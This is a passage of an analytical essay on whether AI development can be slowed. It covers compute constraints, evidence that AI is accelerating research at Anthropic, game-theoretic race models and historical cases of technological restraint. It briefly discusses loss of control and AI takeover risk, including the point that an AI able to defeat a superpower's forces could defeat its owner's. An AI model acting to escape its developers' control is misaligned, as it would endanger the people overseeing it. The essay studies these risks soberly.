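Some constraints on the speed of AI development can't be removed in the short run, whatever anyone decides. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print their finest patterns. A new chip factory takes several years to build. A large data centre usually takes one to three years, and the wait for a connection to the electricity grid can be longer.

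These limits stop AI companies from growing faster than their suppliers can support, but do not oblige them to grow that fast. The limits are also partly the result of earlier choices, since today's chip supply depends on what manufacturers decided to build several years ago, based on guesses about future demand. A decision to build fewer chip factories would likewise take years to have much effect. It would hardly change the pace of AI development before the end of the decade, because existing factories and chips would remain in use.

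Changing what existing chips do is much quicker. A frontier company divides its computing power between serving customers, training new models and running research experiments. Once it has paid for a data centre, it has a strong reason to keep the machines busy, but it can do that by serving customers. If its executives moved half of the research chips to customer service next week, frontier research would slow and the company might even earn more that quarter. It would lose out later, when a rival released a better model. The obstacle in that case is competition rather than a shortage of electricity.

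### A worked example

*Effective compute* is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose that training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year, and that algorithms improve enough each year to get the same result with a third of the computing power. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15 each year. If companies stopped increasing their training compute, effective compute would still grow by a factor of 3 each year.

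Researchers usually compare such rates on a logarithmic scale, because capability scores tend to rise by similar steps each time effective compute is multiplied by the same number. On that scale, the remaining rate is

log 3 / log 15 ≈ 0.41,

or 41% of the former rate. Progress that used to take one year would take nearly two and a half.

This may overstate what would remain, because researchers need computing power to improve algorithms. They have to test their ideas, and most ideas fail. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

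software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling labour alone would speed up software progress by about 46%, and doubling compute alone would speed it up by about 37%. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that growth in labour and compute used to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find, which kept the overall rate of progress steady. If either stopped growing, the rate would fall.

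Suppose that research compute has also grown fivefold a year, that the number of researchers has doubled every year, and that this was just enough to keep algorithms improving threefold a year. If all computing power, including the part used for experiments, were then frozen while hiring continued, Greenblatt's formula implies that algorithms would improve by a factor of about 2.3 in the first year and 1.8 in the second, eventually settling at about 1.5 a year. These amount to 31%, 22% and 14% of the original rate of progress, compared with 41% in the simple calculation.

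The figures depend on my assumption about hiring and on exponents that nobody has measured well, but the direction of the effect is hard to avoid if experiments need compute. Some algorithms also show their full advantage only at large scale. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over older designs grows as training runs get bigger, so a freeze would reduce the benefit of finding the next such design.

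It therefore matters which compute stops growing. If companies froze only the size of their training runs, they could use the spare chips for experiments, and algorithms might improve faster than before. Tadepalli favours regulating research compute for this kind of reason. The calculation could also underestimate the remaining progress, because AI models now do some of the research. If they add labour faster than hiring did, software could keep improving quickly on a fixed stock of chips, at least until running those models leaves too few chips for experiments.

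### What a steady trend line shows

The pace of AI progress depends partly on how fast people buy computing power, although smooth curves make it look like a fact of nature. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that scaling laws predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power, and that a year or two more of this would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Scaling laws relate capability to computing power, not to time, so the forecast of a year or two also depends on people continuing to buy more computing power at roughly the present rate.

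They do so partly because it has paid. According to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times when he wrote in 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power, which helps produce models that bring in more revenue. Each cycle requires customers to renew their subscriptions, a board to approve the spending, investors to accept the risk, and suppliers to take the order. The trend line is smooth because it combines many such decisions, and because people plan around the trend they expect, as chip makers did with Moore's law.

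Smooth progress in AI does not show that developers were unable to slow down. A pension fund's balance can also rise smoothly for thirty years, even though its members could have stopped paying in.

The curve doesn't show that the companies were free to stop, either. If every company spent as much as it could because it feared its rivals, the line would be just as smooth. A more informative test is whether the line bends when spending changes. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributed the faster growth of time horizons since 2024 to rapidly increasing spending on reinforcement learning. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would make up a sizable fraction of all compute spending and could no longer grow so much faster than the total. There is little sign of that slowdown so far, but the explanation for 2024 and 2025 could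 still be right if something else has since replaced reinforcement learning as a source of faster growth.

### When AI does part of the research

AI itself is the obvious candidate for what is speeding up AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. METR had already begun to study this at Anthropic, where it had access to internal benchmark scores, measurements of computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

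METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports an estimate of about 80%.

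Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research has doubled in speed.

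Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, points out that doubling overall progress requires a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. In the worked example, training compute supplies more than half of the growth. If it stays on trend, algorithms have to improve about 3.5 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses somewhat different figures and puts the required speedup in algorithms at 2 to 3 times. She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so the gain in labour has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She then raises it to perhaps 10 because ideas have been getting harder to find. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a figure close to this, with Anthropic staff who use the best internal model estimating that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without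 AI.

I don't put much weight on the match. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a similar staff survey, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. OpenAI's survey also suggests a much smaller gain. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team of six with agents is worth a team of ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Someone who was 12 times as productive should be willing to give up more than 90% of the team. The companies use different models, and people may not like trading away their colleagues, but these answers are too far apart to support a precise estimate.

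Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic accelerated but disputes METR's 80%. If AI made researchers more productive, he argues, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and this extra compute explains part of the acceleration. If labour and research compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain under Greenblatt's exponents. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. METR's finding about *training* compute does not contradict this, because experiments use a separate part of the budget. Naam cites a similar analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

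For someone who wants to know whether the pace can be changed, Tadepalli's division is more useful than crediting AI with the extra experiments, because Anthropic's executives had to decide to spend more on experiments and could spend less. One might still argue that AI should get the credit, since the extra experiments would not have been worth running without it.

The strongest evidence against full automation comes from ordinary work inside the companies. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes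 at OpenAI, after correcting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

Naam's figures are a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend the benchmark line. They don't refute the claim that research has sped up, because a researcher can benefit greatly from an agent that fails half the time if she can spot the failures easily. METR was told that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and contributes little on its own. The evidence therefore supports the claim that research at Anthropic has sped up, though by an uncertain amount and with people still in charge. The evidence for other companies is much weaker.

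The future speed of AI development depends on whether recursive self-improvement makes the acceleration compound. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but progress could be slower because each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas and experiments still take time and chips. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

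Even a partial shift changes who controls the pace. Weizenbaum's argument relied on the ability of the people doing the work to refuse it. If ten researchers with agents can do what a hundred did before, a refusal by most of the staff slows the company much less, and government restrictions on hiring or visas achieve less too. Power moves to the executives who allocate chips and decide what the agents may do, and to anyone who can regulate those executives. They could stop the agents within hours, much faster than anyone could dismiss a research department. But they would have less time to decide. If capabilities grow twice as fast, a board that meets every three months has to consider six months of progress at the old rate at each meeting.

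## Working out when competition leaves a developer no choice

A chief executive who has the power to slow frontier research may say that competition leaves her no choice. She is claiming that her company would do worse by holding back, whatever its rivals did. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, can show what would have to be true for her to be right.

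### Three games

The 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, models the race to superintelligence as a game in which two developers each decide whether to race or hold back. If neither builds superintelligence, nothing changes and each scores 0. If one wins and keeps control of its AI, it scores, say, 100 and its rival scores −100. If the winner loses control, both suffer a disaster. One of the essay's examples treats disaster as nine times as bad as winning is good, so each would score −900. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

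Suppose the winner has a 5% chance of losing control. A developer that races alone can then expect 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50. The rest of its scores follow in the same way:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0 | −140 |
| Developer races | 50 | −45 |

Racing is better in both columns, so both developers race and get −45, when they could have had 0 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Martin compares the position of Anthropic and OpenAI to it. A promise to hold back does little to help, because each side gains by breaking it, so the developers need someone who can change the payoffs.

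Now suppose the chance of losing control is 20%:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0 | −260 |
| Developer races | −100 | −180 |

A developer should now hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and race if it expects its rival to race. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, but can each catch a rabbit alone. Neither developer wants to race if the other holds back, so the obstacle to restraint is doubt about what the other will do. With these numbers, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same.

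Both tables assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser's AI brings a separate 20% risk, the chance of disaster when both race rises to 36%:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0 | −260 |
| Developer races | −100 | −324 |

Holding back is now better in both columns, so each developer has a reason to do it even if no other does, and no treaty is needed. Game theorists call this kind of game *harmony*.

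The dilemma turns into a stag hunt when the chance of disaster passes 10%. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more, so on these payoffs they should not describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. But the payoffs that matter are the decision-maker's own. One commenter on the essay points out that for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. Such a leader might value winning at far more than a ninth of the loss they fear from disaster, which would put their threshold above 10%.

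In this model, the fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer whose rival holds back is in no danger of losing. People who want to race often stress how terrible it would be to lose, and that fear does increase the trust that restraint requires. If the harm from losing were 300 instead of 100, a developer in the 20% case would need to be 62% sure that its rival would hold back.

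### Moving from one game to another

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked how AI companies could avoid a race to the bottom on safety. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They wrote the decision in a general form. Let *p* be the chance that the rival cooperates, and let *a* be the payoff when both cooperate, *b* when a company cooperates alone, *c* when it exploits a cooperative rival, and *d* when neither cooperates. A company should cooperate if

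*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

There are therefore five ways to make cooperation more attractive: raise trust (*p*), raise the reward for mutual care (*a*), reduce the loss from being careful alone (*b*), reduce the gain from betrayal (*c*), or increase the loss from a mutual race (*d*).

A fine for racing lowers *c* and *d*. In the 5% table, a fine of 60 lowers the payoff for racing alone from 50 to −10, and the dilemma becomes a stag hunt. A fine of 100 makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. A company that really is in a prisoner's dilemma therefore has a good reason to ask for such a fine, provided it applies to its rivals too.

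Drug companies, like AI developers, profit from being early. Askell and colleagues think they don't race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete on everything else.

It also helps if companies face the same choice repeatedly, because one that cheats can expect retaliation in later rounds. A repeated prisoner's dilemma can therefore resemble a stag hunt. This works less well if AI advances so quickly that one round decides everything, or when the leaders are close enough that a small betrayal can win the lead.

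### Racing to the precipice

The tables offer only two choices, but real companies can be slightly less careful than their rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of race. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

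A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*, or how bad each team finds the other's victory. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and suppose the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of just under *s* − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. The runner-up stays behind if

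*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3, the results are:

| Enmity | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, for example, the runner-up could overtake by cutting its safety to 0.3, which is worth 0.3. Staying behind is also worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking.

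If neither team has a lead, any enmity between them drives safety to zero, because each can overtake the other by being slightly less careful. A legal minimum level of safety would stop the fall at that level, even if it didn't make the teams friendlier.

Enmity is easy to overestimate because it measures how bad a rival's victory would be relative to a disaster. In the earlier tables, losing is 200 worse than winning and a disaster is 1,000 worse, so enmity is 0.2 and a lead of 0.2 would be enough for total safety. Two developers may hate each other and still have low enmity in this sense if both fear the technology enough.

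#### More teams and more information

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. At enmity 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
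| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

More surprisingly, information about where teams stand makes the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know its position only slightly improves its chance of winning by cutting safety, and it bears the extra risk if it wins. A leader that knows its rival is just behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Total ignorance is the safest case, though public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low.

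This is a problem for anyone who wants to control the pace of AI by measuring it publicly, because developers in a stag hunt need more information. But the two results concern different kinds of information. Proof that a rival is keeping its promise makes restraint easier, while news that the rival is just behind makes it harder. An inspector could confirm that a company is complying without publishing its scores.

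### Do the assumptions hold?

By Epoch AI's count, the lead in AI changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks, so companies that fell behind were evidently able to come back. Most race models instead assume that the winner takes all, or nearly all. Askell and colleagues point out that a race for a new technology may have no finish line, and that followers can build on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes in the market. In such a race, a company that slows down loses money and position but can still recover.

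The same count suggests that leads are small, and in the Armstrong model small leads leave little room for safety. The count is therefore evidence both that a developer can recover from a delay and that the pressure to cut corners is real. It cannot rule out a permanent lead in the future, which could arise if recursive self-improvement allowed a leader to pull steadily away. Anyone who expects this should be able to say which capability would make the lead permanent and why rivals could not copy it in time.

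A further assumption is that safety always slows development. Askell and colleagues need to assume only that money spent on safety speeds up development less than money spent elsewhere. Some precautions may not slow a company at all, because customers want reliable models and a serious accident can delay a company for longer than the precaution would have. Suppose raising safety from 0 to 0.5 doesn't slow development. A leader with a lead of 0.3 could then raise safety to 0.8 without falling behind. The chance of disaster would be 20%, compared with 70% at enmity 1 or 40% at enmity 0.5 when all safety slows development. Research into precautions that take less time can therefore reduce the risk even if nobody slows down.

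In the models, rivals also can't make binding commitments. This is much more plausible for states than for companies in the same country, where the legislature can pass laws to fine them, inspect them or withdraw their permits. When an American company says it is in a prisoner's dilemma with another American company, it is describing a situation that American law could change.

### Recent models of states

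*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between pausing and racing, where racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. The paper's equations then imply that if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, each state should race whatever its rival does. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Above 8.9, each should pause even if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8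 and 2.2, because extra speed then adds less to a state's chance of winning.

Two states can face different choices when one is ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both behave alike, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader should then pause whatever the follower does, while the follower should race. Competition could therefore leave the follower no choice without giving the leader a good excuse to race.

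The "moratorium" in this paper, though, resembles very careful development more than a ban, because a state that pauses can still win in the paper's equations. At equal capability, it has an 18% chance of winning even against a rival that races, and if both pause, one of them wins safely. The thresholds therefore don't show that a state would gain from never building superintelligence.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a gloomier conclusion for RAND, an American research organisation. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline speed and a faster, riskier one. Both have reason to accelerate as long as the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks are larger, cooperation becomes more stable, although the countries may still race. They assume that exactly one country will build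 AGI, so their model can't be used to argue that someone must build it.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. These models differ less than their titles suggest. In all of them, the outcome depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with the prize, which cannot be determined by game theory.

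RAND has also published an alternative to both racing and slowing down, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). It advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, partly by preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. In the terms of Askell and colleagues, a country that could withstand a rival's success would lose less by being careful alone, and so would have less reason to race.

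### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They grant the race's supporters the assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

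If both assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this danger if China did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. But the argument assumes that China understands the stakes, and the project would be too big to hide. If China expects to win, American victory is far from certain.

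Even a state that won the race would have to control the AI it had built. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could presumably defeat its owner's too. Katzke and Futerman add that the military advantage would be decisive only if capabilities grew extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and that control is hardest when growth is very fast. If control succeeded, the few people who held it would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, so a country that raced to protect democracy might lose its own.

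They conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a *trust dilemma*. They admit that fear could still drive a state to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it. To change that decision, an agreement would have to lower the chance of China building it to less than 10%.

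Katzke and Futerman think imperfect inspection could achieve this, because the worse a race is compared with mutual restraint, the less confidence each side needs in the other. This holds when the race is worse because disaster is worse. In the 20% table, making disaster 99 times as bad as winning is good reduces the required confidence from 44% to 4%. But the required confidence rises when defeat is worse, as it did from 44% to 62%. American leaders who mainly fear Chinese dominance would therefore need strong inspections.

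The argument also works only against people who expect a decisive advantage. Someone who wants the United States to stay a year ahead in ordinary military and commercial AI can reject that assumption and keep racing. Katzke and Futerman's optimism about inspection depends on telling a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI, which is difficult when the companies closest to superintelligence are training general models for paying customers.

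In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less sure that a race would provoke an attack. They find it hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war over another's apparently harmless research, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such leaders would be less likely to start a war, but also less likely to notice that they were losing control. Rendall and colleagues still think war is possible, especially if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

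### The race to the top

Amodei says competition can also reward care. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", job candidates and customers press developers to be careful, a pressure he compares to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He also expects rivals to adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and he expects detailed public analyses of risk to improve society's oversight. He does not use the phrase to mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

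In the Armstrong model, this would let a company take some precautions without falling behind, provided they attract enough good engineers to make up for the lost speed. But this can only work for practices that candidates notice and like. An engineer may admire a company for publishing its safety tests and still prefer to work wherever the most capable model is. Recruitment is therefore a better reason to expect more testing than to expect slower development.

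Mowshowitz replies that by competing to build superintelligence, Anthropic encourages other companies to compete harder at that as well as at safety. He thinks this is a poor trade because what Anthropic considers the top in safety is still "woefully inadequate", and that a company could set the same example from second place. He also doubts the evidence from recruitment, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice when they expect Anthropic to like hearing it, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of the practice's appeal.

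Suppose a careful company enters the race and narrows the gap between the two leading teams from 0.3 to 0.1, at enmity 0.5. In the model, this raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%. To bring it back to 40%, the company's example would have to let whoever leads take half of all safety precautions without slowing down. Amodei has not shown that the benefits of Anthropic's example are anywhere near that large.

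### Before accepting "we had no choice"

The plea is a claim that the developer was in a prisoner's dilemma and could not get out of it. A reader can test it by establishing these facts:

| Fact to establish | What would count against the plea |
|---|---|
| How likely the developer thought a disaster was, and how bad | By its own estimates, racing against a restrained rival was a bad bet |
| What it expected its rivals to do | It never asked them, or they had offered to hold back if it did |
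| What falling behind would have cost | Companies in a similar position had recovered |
| How far ahead it was | It had a lead and used none of it for safety |
| How much speed the precaution would have cost | The precaution would have paid for itself in customers, staff or avoided accidents |
| Whether anyone could have bound all the rivals | A legislature could have done so, and the developer lobbied against it |

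## Checking the claim against technologies that were held back or raced for

If rivalry and technical possibility decided what people build, hardly anyone would forgo a valuable technology. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists about ten that scientists, regulators or the public slowed out of caution, including geoengineering, fracking and some vaccine research. She infers that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought". AI Impacts, a research group Grace co-founded, has since collected such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. Its researchers look for people who could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others.

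A list like this is weak evidence until someone checks what the people on it gave up and whether anybody cheated. The first four histories below describe attempts at restraint, and the last describes a race.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, learned to join DNA from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the argument about safety to an experiment planned by Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz. Robert Pollack, a colleague elsewhere, worried that genes from a tumour virus might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg could not promise that his staff were safe, so he postponed the work. Other laboratories carried on, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had given *E. coli* a gene for resistance to an antibiotic.

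In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to halt some experiments. *Trust in Science* explains that the request covered only two types of experiment, one involving genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins and the other involving DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

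The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the agreement into guidelines in July 1976. Laboratories needed airlocks and showers for the riskiest experiments, and for others had to use weakened bacteria, of which only one in 100 million should survive outside. Congress passed no law, but the NIH could withdraw a laboratory's funding. Companies that took no NIH money followed the guidelines voluntarily (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). In Europe, the European Molecular Biology Organization helped to shape the rules (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across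 the Atlantic*).

The best-known breach came after the moratorium, in early 1977, when a San Francisco group hurrying to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The group then had to destroy the results and start again.

The danger turned out to be small. By 2004, when Berg wrote *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, scientists had done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health, and the NIH had long since relaxed its rules. The biologists had given up some months of work and perhaps the chance to be first, but little money, because there was no industry yet, though one was close. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Berg doubts that the same method would work for later controversies, where economic interests and moral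 disagreements are already entrenched. In frontier AI, the economic interests are extremely entrenched.

### Cloned and edited children

Scottish researchers produced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned child. Many countries forbid human cloning, but the United States has no federal ban, so law can't be the whole explanation. Cloning is also dangerous and inefficient, and few parents seem to want it.

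Germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants inherit, is a more useful case because somebody broke the rule. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to make children before it was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and a year later China made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos.

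He Jiankui's breach strengthened the rule. Other scientists did not have to copy him to keep their jobs, and no country lost anything because the first edited children were born in China. A company whose rival has trained a better model, however, is under pressure to match it.

Germline editing also has a substitute, since most couples who carry a serious inherited disease can have their embryos tested and a healthy one implanted. The restraint may not last, either, as several American start-ups had raised money to develop embryo editing by 2025.

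### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, without waiting for any other country. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that American research might help poorer states build their own. The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It now has 188 parties, but no system for checking whether they comply.

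The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, many of them at institutes that officially did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after one institute's director defected in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

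Soviet leaders seem to have cheated partly because they assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The Americans were not, but Nixon had given the Soviets no way to verify that. Cooperation failed as one would expect in a stag hunt when the players don't trust each other. Once the institutes existed, their managers also had budgets and careers to defend.

American restraint outlasted about twenty years of Soviet cheating without any obvious military disadvantage, and Imperiale and Casadevall report no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent since the convention took effect. A determinist would say this was easy for a country with nuclear weapons, and Nixon's reasons support that reading. The case shows that a leader can sometimes safely stop alone, but it is weak evidence about a technology that would give a cheating rival a decisive advantage.

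### Nuclear power

Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), compared four countries that had access to the same nuclear technology. Among them, France decided to rely on nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, without a parliamentary debate, and now gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants. Italy held a referendum after the Chernobyl disaster and closed all four of its plants by 1990. In a second vote in 2011, 94% of voters rejected a revival. Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and switched off the last ones in 2023.

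The United States almost stopped building nuclear reactors without ever deciding to. Its regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. American companies have completed only two reactors that they started after 1978, both begun in Georgia in 2013. Because they built so few, they also learned less about how to build them cheaply.

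Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's nuclear capacity added $3.4 billion a year in operating and climate costs and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The closures saved about $0.2 billion a year in waste and accident risk. For the United States, he calculates that cheaper nuclear plants could have saved $16 billion a year by replacing coal, but almost nothing in direct costs by replacing natural gas. This supports the view that people give up a technology more easily when they have a substitute. But Germany's substitute was partly coal, whose pollution kills people, so a substitute can be close in price and still be much worse.

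Demand from AI companies is now weakening this restraint. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises attempts to speed up approval of nuclear plants for these companies' data centres, arguing that haste could make the plants less safe.

### The atomic bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years because he feared what people would do with it. In 1939, after German chemists had split the uranium atom, he helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt approved a serious programme in October 1941. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American national income.

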